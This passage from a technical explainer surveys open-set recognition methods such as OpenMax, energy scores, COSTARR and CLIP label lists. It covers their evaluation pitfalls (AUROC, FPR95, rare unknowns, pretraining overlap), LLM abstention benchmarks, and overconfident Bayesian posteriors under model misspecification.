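We could try to teach a network to answer "none of the above" by training it with an extra class for miscellaneous pictures. Günther et al. (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, distinguish known unknowns, who are people in the data but of no interest, from unknown unknowns, whom the system has never seen. A network can learn to assign the known unknowns to the extra class. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, accept this use of an extra class but say that training with all possible unknown objects is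 impossible. If the extra class contains wolves and foxes, the network may well assign a coyote to it, but there is no particular reason to expect the same for a toaster.

### Distance from the known classes

A classifier can also reject unknown inputs without modelling them, by checking only whether each input is close enough to a known class. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses a simple test of this kind to recognise drones by their radio signals. A network turns each signal into a list of features. For every known type of drone, the program calculates the average features and the distances of the training signals from that average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The cut-off is the mean distance plus three standard deviations. If the distances for one type average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off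 is 7, so a signal at 7.5 is too far away to be that type. Signals that fail the test for their nearest type go into a pool for later clustering.

The three-standard-deviation rule assumes that the distances follow a bell curve even far out in the tail, where there are few training examples to test this. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax method instead models the tail with a Weibull distribution. This choice is based on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The theory shows that these extremes tend to follow one of a few standard distributions, including the Weibull, even when most of the data does not follow a bell curve.

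The preparation takes place after ordinary training:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the raw scores for all the classes, just before softmax. Bendale and Boult call this list the activation vector.
2. For each class, average the activation vectors of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. They used the largest 20.

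The fitted distribution gives F(d), an estimate of the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for that class:

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ)

The values τ, λ and κ are the distribution's shift, scale and shape. When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and corrects the top α of them (Bendale and Boult found that α = 10 worked best). The class in place i gets the weight

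ωᵢ = 1 − [(α − i) / α] × F(dᵢ)

so a large distance lowers the weight, and it does so most for the leading class. (The published pseudocode has the exponential term in place of F, which would penalise *nearby* inputs, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.) Each score vᵢ is then multiplied by its weight, and whatever it loses goes to a new class, "unknown":

v₀ = v₁(1 − ω₁) + v₂(1 − ω₂) + …

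Finally, softmax converts the corrected scores and v₀ into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a chosen threshold.

Suppose the three leading classes score 6, 2 and 1, and the rest score too low to matter. The image is far from the average of the first class, with F = 0.78, so that class's weight is 1 − 0.9 × 0.78, or about 0.3. The other two classes have weights of 0.9 and 1.

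| | Score | Weight | Corrected score | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Class 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Class 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Unknown | | | 4.4 | | 0.85 |

The 0.85 depends on an arbitrary constant, which can be added to every class score without changing the softmax probabilities. Scores of 1, −3 and −4 also give the first class a softmax probability of 0.98, but with the same weights, OpenMax then gives "unknown" a score of 0.4 and a probability of only 0.51. The output is therefore better read as a score that tends to be higher for strange inputs than as a probability.

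OpenMax can catch some confident errors because the distance covers the scores for all the classes. A real hammerhead shark also gets fairly high scores for great white sharks and whales, and low ones for baseballs. Researchers can construct "fooling" images, meaningless to a person, that a network classifies as a hammerhead with near certainty. These images have a high hammerhead score but lack the usual pattern of scores for related classes, so they are far from the hammerhead average. An unlisted species of shark can have nearly the right pattern, and Bendale and Boult say OpenMax will probably accept it.

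Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of activation vectors, not in the space of images. A network can map two completely different pictures to nearly the same vector, so the pictures it accepts as sharks may still include some that look nothing like sharks. The method also relies on assumptions about the unknown, since they suggest using sample images from outside the known classes to choose α, the rejection threshold and the number of tail distances. Fitting more of the tail made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

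### Thresholds on a trained network

OpenMax is still a common reference method, according to *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (2026), but many systems use something simpler. They compute one number from a trained network and reject the input if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, list the classic choices, each of which works only if unknown inputs behave in a particular way:

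| Score | Reject when | What it assumes about an unknown input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | the highest probability is low | the network hesitates between classes |
| Maximum logit | the highest raw score is low | no single class matches strongly |
| Energy | the energy is high | the classes together match weakly |
| Nearest neighbour | the closest training examples are far away | its features are unlike those of known inputs |

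"Logit" is another name for the raw score. The energy, as Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, define it, combines the raw scores o₁ to o_K of all K classes:

energy = −log(exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_K))

In the first section, the logits (9.21, 0, 0) and (−90.79, −100, −100) both gave the first class a softmax probability of 0.9998. Their maximum logits are 9.21 and −90.79, and their energies are about −9.21 and 90.79, so either the maximum logit or the energy can separate them.

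The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of softmax, and it would equal P(D) if each raw score were the logarithm of prior times likelihood. Energy would then measure exactly how improbable an input is. However, ordinary training depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if we add 50 to all the scores for one picture and subtract 50 from all the scores for another. Training therefore does not force the sum to behave like a probability, and whether energy works has to be tested on trained networks.

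Energy and maximum logit can also give different results. In a network with 1,000 classes, an input with a score of 2 for every class has an energy of −(2 + log 1,000), or about −8.9. An input with a score of 8.9 for one class and very low scores for all the others has the same energy. The first input is much more suspicious than the second when measured by maximum logit or maximum softmax.

Practitioners usually set the threshold using known data. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a popular rule that sets it at the lowest confidence the classifier gives to any known-class example. A single blurred training picture can then lower the threshold for every input. A rule less sensitive to outliers sets the threshold to accept, say, 95 per cent of known inputs. That fixes the share of known inputs the system wrongly rejects, but does not limit the share of unknown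 inputs it wrongly accepts, which could be 5 per cent or 90.

Zhao and colleagues instead detect unknown inputs by adding random noise to the network's parameters several times and measuring how far its average prediction moves. In their data, predictions for known inputs moved more than predictions for unknown ones, so the method rejects inputs whose predictions are stable. A further stage trains new classifiers using the rejected inputs as examples of the unknown, which requires a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use. The evaluation somewhat favoured the method, because they tuned its settings on validation data that included a fifth of the samples from the classes used as unknowns in the test.

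Chen and colleagues object to any single score because it measures only whether an input looks familiar in general. Their method, EGUR-A, checks whether there are good enough grounds for assigning the input to the predicted class. The input has to be close to training examples of that class, clearly closer to them than to any other class's examples, surrounded mostly by examples of that class, and nearer to that class's centre than to any other's. Each condition gets a strength from 0 to 1, and EGUR-A uses the lowest. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, it uses 0.1, whereas the average would be 0.68.

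The method combines this result with a general check on how much of the input's features lies outside the main patterns in the training data. It sets the balance between the two using only known data, but in some cases it then shifts the balance by a fixed step towards the general check. Chen and colleagues justify this step by its effect on unknown aircraft, so the design does use some knowledge of unknowns.

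*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) estimates how reliable each of the system's decisions is, without changing the acceptance rule.

### Training with sample outliers

A network can be trained to be unsure about unknown inputs. Some methods train it on pictures from outside the known classes and penalise any confident answer. A common penalty is the average of −log p over the classes, where p is the probability the network gives to each class. With three classes, an output of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a penalty of 3.08, and equal probabilities have the lowest possible penalty, 1.10. The network has no "other" class, but it learns to spread its probability evenly on pictures like the outside ones used in training, so that a threshold on its confidence will reject them.

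*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) says that such losses make systems more robust but require a curated set of outliers. They rely on future unknowns resembling those outliers, or at least on the network's low confidence carrying over to them. Other methods generate artificial outliers, but Zhao and colleagues warn that these may not represent real unknown data.

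Lyu and Beksi find their outliers in unlabelled data. Their system chooses which pictures to send to a person for labelling and tries to avoid those from irrelevant classes. In each round, it treats the unlabelled pictures with the highest energy as probable unknowns, then trains the network to give them even higher energy and the labelled pictures lower energy. This method needs no curated set of outliers, but it selects them using the network's own energy scores, so it misses unknown pictures that already have low energy because they look like a known class.

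### Features that the classifier ignores

A network's last layer computes the raw score for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Many of the weights are close to zero, because a feature that helps to recognise one class is often irrelevant to another. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that these small weights discard the evidence that would reveal an unknown input, an idea they call the attenuation hypothesis.

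Suppose the class "dog" has weights of 1, 1 and 0 on three features, and a typical dog has feature values of 4, 4 and 0. Its score is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. An unknown animal with values of 4, 4 and 6 also scores 8 because the third feature has a weight of zero, so maximum logit can't separate the two.

COSTARR keeps both versions of the features. It joins the original values to the weighted ones, which gives (4, 4, 0, 4, 4, 0) for the typical dog and (4, 4, 6, 4, 4, 0) for the unknown animal. It then compares each list with the average list for dogs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

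similarity = (1 + cosine) / 2

COSTARR score = similarity × raw score rescaled to between 0 and 1

If the average matches the typical dog, the dog's cosine is 1 and the unknown animal's is 64 / (8 × 10) = 0.8. Their similarities are 1 and 0.9. If both have a rescaled raw score of 0.7, their final scores are 0.70 and 0.63, so a threshold between these values would reject the unknown animal.

In one of Rabinowitz and colleagues' examples, the gap between known and unknown inputs was proportionally wider with COSTARR scores than with raw scores. For one class of pictures, the raw scores averaged 8.96 for known inputs and 8.14 for unknown inputs that the network had confidently put in that class. The COSTARR scores for the same two groups averaged 0.65 and 0.37.

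PostMax, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, divides the highest raw score by the length of the feature list. It would also work here, since the unknown animal's feature list is longer (8.2 against 5.7). But PostMax assumes that unknown inputs have larger features than known ones, and other researchers have observed the opposite. COSTARR makes the weaker assumption that an unknown input has an unusual combination of features for the class the network predicts.

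Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the COSTARR score as roughly the probability that the input belongs to a known class and that the predicted class is right. This interpretation assumes that the rescaled raw score can be treated as a probability. A known input that the network misclassifies usually gets a low score too, because COSTARR compares it with the wrong class. They consider this a possible advantage, since rejecting the input prevents an error.

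COSTARR is worse than OpenMax at limiting open space risk. If we double every feature of an accepted input, the angle stays the same and the raw score normally rises, so COSTARR accepts the new input too, and we can keep doubling without limit. Bendale and Boult warned that cosine distance alone leaves open space unrestricted for this reason. Rabinowitz and colleagues still report that COSTARR did better than PostMax on all five networks they tested, so a method can do well on such tests without bounding the region it accepts.

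### Naming the unwanted classes

Vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP let users describe unwanted classes in words. They learn from captioned pictures and place pictures and text in the same feature space. To classify a picture, a program compares it with the name of each class and applies softmax to the similarities, usually after multiplying them by a large constant such as 100.

Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat". With only these two names, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. If somebody adds "fox", with a similarity of 0.30, the new name gets 0.99 and the program can reject the picture, without anyone having to collect pictures of foxes. The program can also take thousands of unwanted names from a dictionary, but it must first remove those too close in meaning to a known class, such as "puppy" or "terrier", which would cause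 it to reject dogs.

This amounts to an "other" class made of many specific alternatives, which avoids having to choose one broad density. But the list of names is still closed, though much longer. A picture of something that no name on the list describes is assigned to the nearest name, and if that name is "dog", the program accepts it with the usual confidence. The model's original training also probably included many foxes, so the fox was missing from the program's labels but was not new to the model. An object that appears in neither the captions nor the dictionary is harder to handle, and adding more names does not help.

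## What tests of open-set classifiers show

To test an open-set classifier, researchers train it on some of the classes in a labelled dataset and hold out the rest as unknowns. They then show it a mix of new pictures from both groups.

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard versions of the test. In one, a network is trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other four are treated as unknown. In a harder version, it is trained on 20 classes and tested with 180 unknown ones. The choice of classes matters because trucks are harder to reject for a network trained on cars than for one trained only on animals. Researchers therefore usually repeat the test with five different splits and average the results.

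### AUROC and the false-positive rate

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates known from unknown inputs and doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. Suppose three known pictures have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown pictures have 0.7 and 0.3. Of the six pairs of one known and one unknown picture, the known picture has the higher confidence in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

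Anyone using an open-set classifier has to set a threshold for rejecting inputs as unknown. A common measure of performance at a set threshold is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent, or FPR95, which researchers define in two opposite ways. Many set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of known inputs and report the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) sets it to reject 95 per cent of unknown inputs and reports the share of known inputs that the system also rejects.

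The two numbers can be very different for the same classifier. Suppose 80 per cent of the unknown inputs are obviously strange, and the other 20 per cent have the same distribution of scores as known inputs. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of known inputs also accepts 95 per cent of these lookalikes, which is 19 per cent of all the unknowns. But to reject 95 per cent of the unknowns, the system has to reject three quarters of the lookalikes, and so three quarters of the known inputs too. The FPR95 is 19 per cent under one definition and 75 per cent under the other. The AUROC is 0.90, which sounds good but doesn't show either problem.

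### When unknown inputs are rare

AUROC and both versions of FPR95 are the same whether unknown inputs are common or rare. In use, the difference is enormous. With one of the classifiers that Bhatti and colleagues tested, catching 95 per cent of the unknown pictures meant rejecting 40 per cent of the known ones. Their test had 6,000 known pictures and 4,000 unknown ones, so about 61 per cent of the rejections were correct. Here is what the same classifier would do with 10,000 inputs if unknowns were rarer:

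| Share of unknowns | Unknowns rejected | Known inputs rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,800 | 2,400 | 61% |
| 10% | 950 | 3,600 | 21% |
| 1% | 95 | 3,960 | 2.3% |

In the last row, a person who checked every rejected input would look at 4,055 of them to find 95 unknowns. For at least half of the rejections to be correct, the classifier could reject at most 95 of the 9,900 known inputs, or just under 1 per cent. The rejections are still useful, because only 5 of the 5,945 accepted inputs are unknown. Whether catching the other 95 unknowns is worth 3,960 false alarms depends on how much harm an accepted unknown does.

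### Accuracy on the known classes

By 2021, researchers had published many methods for open-set recognition, most of them with large reported gains over a plain threshold on the maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues investigated how much of the gain came from the methods themselves. They trained a plain network and two versions of a leading method on the standard small benchmarks, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC, which measures how well a network separates known classes from unknown ones.

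They then improved the plain network with ordinary techniques, such as longer training and more varied distortions of the training pictures, and used the maximum logit as the score. The improved network beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. When they gave the leading method the same improved training, it was hardly any better than the improved plain network.

Their explanation is that accurate networks tend to be better calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the answers they give with 70 per cent confidence are right. If low confidence is a sign of a likely mistake, it may also be a sign of an unknown class. But calibration is about inputs from the known classes, so this explanation is plausible but doesn't guarantee the correlation. On ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and many kinds of network, the correlation was weaker, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar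 to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

Bhatti and colleagues' results also suggest that the network matters more than the score. They took three pretrained networks, left them unchanged, and trained only a final layer on six CIFAR-10 classes. These are the AUROCs for four scores, where Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary:

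| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with CLIP raised the AUROC by at least 0.22 for every score, and the four scores' AUROCs with CLIP were within 0.04 of each other. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, though, the AUROC ranged from chance to a modest 0.71, depending on the score. This was a class project with one small dataset and a single split of the classes, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

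With ResNet-50 and maximum softmax, the threshold had to be 0.9995 to detect 95 per cent of the unknown pictures. The remaining one in 20 received a probability above 0.9995 for a class it did not belong to.

### Do newer scores do better?

In later work, Rabinowitz and colleagues agree with Vaze and colleagues that OpenMax and a related early method were not much better than a good ordinary classifier. They argue that newer methods are much better, citing their ImageNet results for COSTARR. Their main measure, operational open-set accuracy, uses a threshold chosen on separate validation data before the test, as an engineer would have to choose it in practice.

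OpenOOD, a large shared benchmark, tests out-of-distribution detection methods on the same data and under the same rules, which makes claims about them easier to check. Version 1.5, released in 2023, extended the comparison to ImageNet and to dozens of methods, and no single method was best on every dataset.

A comparison by Chen and colleagues shows how much the ranking can change. Rabinowitz and colleagues had picked SCALE and NNGuide as the strongest existing out-of-distribution scores for their own ImageNet tests. SCALE rescales a network's internal features, and NNGuide adjusts its confidence using similar training examples. Chen and colleagues tried both on three datasets, using the same pretrained network throughout. The AUROCs were:

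| Score | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet, similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.846 |
| Energy | 0.831 | 0.555 | 0.901 |
| SCALE | 0.814 | 0.545 | 0.895 |
| NNGuide | 0.806 | 0.527 | 0.903 |

All three newer scores beat maximum softmax on ImageNet but did worse than it on birds and aircraft. A score chosen for its ImageNet results would have done little better than guessing on aircraft.

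### Near and far unknowns

For a classifier of seabirds, a gull species outside its known classes is a near unknown, and a photograph of gravel is a far one. Vaze and colleagues found that this difference matters much more than openness, which depends only on the number of classes. They built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control the difference. The benchmark uses birds, cars and aircraft, for which experts have defined the classes, and ImageNet categories chosen for their similarity to the known ones.

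Chen and colleagues measured what share of the worst near unknowns, those to which the underlying classifier gives a confidence of at least 0.9, the complete system accepts. In a test with 50 known and 50 unknown types of aircraft, a system using a ResNet-50 network and a maximum softmax threshold accepted 48 per cent of these unknowns. With DINOv2, a stronger pretrained network, the share rose to 87 per cent.

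This result is compatible with the link between accuracy and open-set performance, because the two findings measure different things. AUROC is calculated over all the unknowns and does not depend on a particular threshold, so a network can rank inputs better overall and still be very confident about the most deceptive ones. ResNet-50 was also not safer in any useful sense, since it accepted and correctly identified only 10 per cent of the known aircraft, compared with 50 per cent for DINOv2.

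The threshold also explains much of the apparent advantage of Chen and colleagues' own method, EGUR-A. It accepted only 7 per cent of the confident unknown aircraft, but it also rejected 70 per cent of the known aircraft, which is more than most users would want. Maximum softmax at its usual threshold rejected 48 per cent of the known aircraft and accepted 87 per cent of the confident unknowns. When Chen and colleagues tightened the softmax threshold to reject 70 per cent of the known aircraft as well, it accepted 33 per cent of the confident unknowns. EGUR-A was still clearly better, but more than two thirds of the original gap had come from its higher overall rejection rate.

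On ImageNet with similar unknowns, EGUR-A accepted 34 per cent of the confident unknowns. Its general check on whether the features fit the training data, used alone, accepted slightly fewer, at 32 per cent. Far unknowns were much easier to reject. When Chen and colleagues tested the bird and aircraft versions on photographs of textures, both rejected every photograph.

### Which decisions to distrust

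AUROC also leaves out mistakes between known classes. An open-set system can accept an unknown input, reject a known one, or accept a known one under the wrong label. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) estimate the risk of each error after the system has decided, so that a person can review the riskiest decisions first. A higher chance that the input is unknown raises the risk if the system accepted it and lowers the risk if the system rejected it.

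Tests of the method covered nine benchmarks of faces, whales and dolphins, voices and text. A ranking scores 1 if it puts decisions in the ideal order for review and 0 if it is no better than random. On one set of faces, with a threshold that accepted 10 per cent of strangers, adding up the risks with equal weights gave a score of 0.44. Choosing the weights on validation data raised this to 0.83.

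The tuned weights can also fail on the rarer kind of error. On questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics, so the tuning focused on those. The resulting score detected wrong rejections with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for wrong acceptances was 0.20, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A person who reviewed the classifier's decisions in the order ranked by this score would have reached most of the accepted unknowns last. That may be acceptable while such errors are rare, but they could become common if the mix of inputs changes.

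The method needs a prior probability that an input is unknown, and Erlygin and colleagues set it to 0.5 on every benchmark. They say that earlier work found the results robust to this choice. The ranking of inputs may well be robust, but the probabilities depend on the prior. If an input has a 90 per cent probability of being unknown under a prior of 0.5, the evidence favours "unknown" by 9 to 1. With a prior of 0.01, the same evidence gives a probability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.99), or about 8 per cent. An optional calibration step can adjust the probabilities if the validation data contain about the same share of unknowns as real use. The method does not treat that share as uncertain, although in practice it often is.

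### Unfamiliar seizures

Medical recordings are a harder test than photographs. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* uses 11,296 fifteen-second recordings of brain activity during seizures, from 206 patients. In each round, a network trained on three of the four common seizure types. The fourth common type and four rare types served as the unknown classes.

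The best of seven scores, Mahalanobis distance, had an average AUROC of 0.66 on the rare types, and maximum softmax had 0.55. On the common type that was missing from training, every score had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 5 per cent of the rare seizures, the best system accepted and correctly classified 19 per cent of the known ones. The network was also mediocre at classifying the three types it was trained on, with an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.74, so the weak results fit the pattern that Vaze and colleagues described.

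Even these figures may be too high, because the patients with rare seizures never appeared in training, so a score could reflect an unfamiliar patient instead of an unfamiliar seizure. The benchmark includes a check for this. When the network had not trained on generalised non-specific seizures, the energy score detected them with an AUROC of 0.60 in new patients and 0.51 in patients whose other seizures were in the training data.

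The labels are a further difficulty, because two of the common types, "focal non-specific" and "generalised non-specific", are what specialists use when a recording does not support a narrower label. Absence seizures, one of the rare types, are a form of generalised seizure. If a network labels one "generalised non-specific", the test counts this vague answer as an error, though it is debatable whether "unknown" would have been more helpful to a doctor.

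### Unknown to which part of the system?

Bhatti and colleagues used frogs, horses, ships and trucks as the unknown classes in their test. CLIP's hundreds of millions of training pictures must have included all four. ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet, whose categories include several kinds of frog, ship and truck. Only the final layer was trained without the unknown classes, because they trained it on the six known ones.

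Vaze and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2021. One network, a vision transformer, did not follow the usual relation between accuracy and AUROC, and they point out that its earlier training had included categories from the "unknown" set. That training could have taught it features that separate those categories from the known ones. A high AUROC would then show that the network can distinguish between two groups of categories it was trained on.

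This is a fair test for many uses. A company that adds a short list of labels to a pretrained network mostly needs it to reject ordinary objects not on the list, and the network will have seen most ordinary objects. The result is much weaker evidence about how the network handles objects newer than its training data, such as a new model of aircraft.

Checking for overlap requires access to the pretraining data, which is often not public. The seizure researchers could check because they had pretrained their own network. They found that 30 of the 206 patients also appeared in its pretraining data, without seizure labels. These 30 included only one of the 17 patients with rare seizures, and the pretraining data contained none of the recordings of those seizures. The unknown seizures were therefore new to the whole network, which may be one reason the results look so much worse than CLIP's. The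 small number of patients and the difficulty of the task may also have contributed.

### Language models

Text classifiers also need a way to reject inputs. An assistant may recognise a fixed list of requests, such as checking a bank balance or booking a flight, but users will ask for other things. Erlygin and colleagues describe CLINC150 as the standard benchmark for this problem. It contains 150 kinds of request, plus out-of-scope requests that match none of them. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, classifiers that handled the listed kinds well were poor at identifying the out-of-scope requests.

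Maximum softmax, a simple score, remains competitive on this test. With BERT, an older language model, and a threshold that accepted 10 per cent of out-of-scope requests, it scored 0.68 for ranking decisions by risk, compared with 0.71 for Erlygin and colleagues' tuned method. A current chatbot could instead receive the 150 kinds of request in its instructions, with "none of these" as an extra answer. Most out-of-scope requests would then be familiar to the model, as frogs are to CLIP, even though they are not on the assistant's list.

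Multiple-choice questions can test the same ability. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "none of the above". A model that picks the city most strongly associated with Australia will answer Sydney. To answer correctly, it has to judge that all three cities are wrong, which it cannot do just by comparing them with each other.

A test that offers "none of the above" also needs questions where that option is wrong, because otherwise a model could get full marks by always choosing it. The share of a model's "none of the above" answers that are correct depends on how often the option is right. If a model chooses it in 60 per cent of the questions where it is right and 20 per cent of those where it is wrong, then half of those answers are correct when the option is right in a quarter of all questions. When the option is right in only one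 question in 20, about 14 per cent of them are correct.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) combines 20 datasets of free-form questions that a model should decline to answer as asked. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a word problem may ask how long a journey takes without giving the speed.

AbstentionBench tested 20 language models and found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24 per cent on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training usually improves the answers. In image classifiers, by contrast, higher accuracy had mostly gone together with better rejection. One plausible reason is that reasoning training rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, and practice problems nearly always have one. A carefully written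 instruction to abstain when appropriate helped, but did not solve the problem. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them, so the 24 per cent figure may not hold for current systems.

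## Why confident errors remain when the model is wrong

Some of the errors in these tests come from too little data or a weak network, and better training can fix them. Others remain however much data arrives because the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The model can even become more confident in these errors as data accumulate, as Jaynes's robot did with its fifty bad widgets.

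### The closest wrong model

A standard measure of how wrong a model is, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the model's probability f(x) for each outcome with the true probability g(x):

D = average of log [g(x) / f(x)], over outcomes x drawn from g

The divergence D is zero if the model gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. After n independent observations, the model's log-likelihood is on average nD below that of the true process. If one wrong model has a divergence of 0.01 and another has 0.02, the odds typically favour the first by about e¹⁰ (22,000) to one after 1,000 observations, and by about e¹⁰⁰ to one after 10,000.

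Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up concentrated in a fixed set of parameter values even if the model is wrong. In the standard case, these are the values with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. The closest model may still be far from the truth, and one cannot tell this from the posterior.

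If the model is correct, Berk's set contains only the true value. Otherwise it may contain several values, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show what can happen with a fair coin. Suppose the only hypotheses are that heads has a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and each has a prior of one half. Both have a divergence of about 0.02, so they are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5:

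odds on 0.6 = 1.5^(heads − tails)

A lead of 12 heads is enough to raise the posterior probability of the hypothesis that the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 above 0.99. In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, so a lead of at least 12 for either side is very likely. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 8.76 per cent of datasets. In the other 91 per cent, one of the two false hypotheses has a posterior probability above 0.99.

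For example, a fair coin could easily give 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips. A model that allows only 0.4 or 0.6 as the probability of heads would then favour 0.6 by about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, even though 0.6 predicts about 6,000 heads. Extreme posteriors become more common with more flips. The posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27 per cent of datasets with 1,000 flips, but in only 0.9 per cent of datasets with a million. If the flips continued forever, the posterior would keep swinging between near certainty that the probability is 0.4 and near certainty that it is 0.6.

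If 0.42 replaces 0.4, it is closer to the truth than 0.6, and its probability approaches 1 in the long run. After 1,000 flips, however, 0.6 still gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of datasets. The log odds of 0.42 against 0.6 then average 7.4, with a standard deviation of 11.5, so chance can easily outweigh the difference in divergence. This happens because the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. If they were 0.4 and 0.42, both would be too low, every extra head would raise the probability of 0.42, and the problem would disappear.

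### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why evolutionary trees inferred from DNA using Bayes' rule often have probabilities near 100 per cent. These trees show which species share a recent common ancestor. The first such calculation gave its tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Different models of how DNA changes sometimes give conflicting trees for the same data, each with a probability near 100 per cent, so some of these probabilities must be wrong.

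In one simulation, four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment. The analysis compared three trees, each pairing the species differently, so the data favoured none of them. The simulated DNA changed faster at some positions than at others, but the analysis assumed one rate for all. The best fit for each tree compensated for this error by including a short branch that did not exist. The three trees were then equally wrong in different ways, like the two coin hypotheses, and in large datasets one of them usually got nearly all the probability.

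A second simulation used the same wrong assumption about rates, but one of the three trees was correct. These are the shares of 1,000 simulated datasets with seriously misleading results:

| DNA positions | Correct tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With enough data, the correct tree becomes the most probable, but ten times as much data can first make a confident error more likely. It is less certain how far this explains the probabilities in published trees. Another explanation is that neighbouring positions in DNA do not change independently, so the models count the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that this problem should be worst within genes, whereas the more extreme probabilities come from DNA outside genes.

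*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich et al., 2020) also documented the problem in prominent applications in economics and neuroscience. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) found that when a regression model wrongly assumed equal noise at every data point, the posterior moved to models with more and more terms as the amount of data grew. Similarly, mixture models with the wrong component shape add spurious clusters.

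### Making the posterior less certain

As with Jaynes's widgets, the best remedy in the coin example is to add the missing hypothesis, if someone can think of it. With 5,050 heads, the data are about 10⁸⁰ times more probable under a fair coin than under a coin with a 0.6 probability of heads, so the fair coin would be strongly favored even if its prior were one in a million. In the species example, the equivalent is to give some prior probability to the tree in which all four species split at once. Yang and Zhu say this resolves the paradox, but biologists may find such a tree implausible, and the posterior becomes extremely sensitive to the tree's prior.

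Other remedies weaken the conclusion without changing the list. Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power, as in the coarsened posterior, and propose a way to choose the power from the data. In the coin example, a power of 0.01 would reduce the odds from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5.

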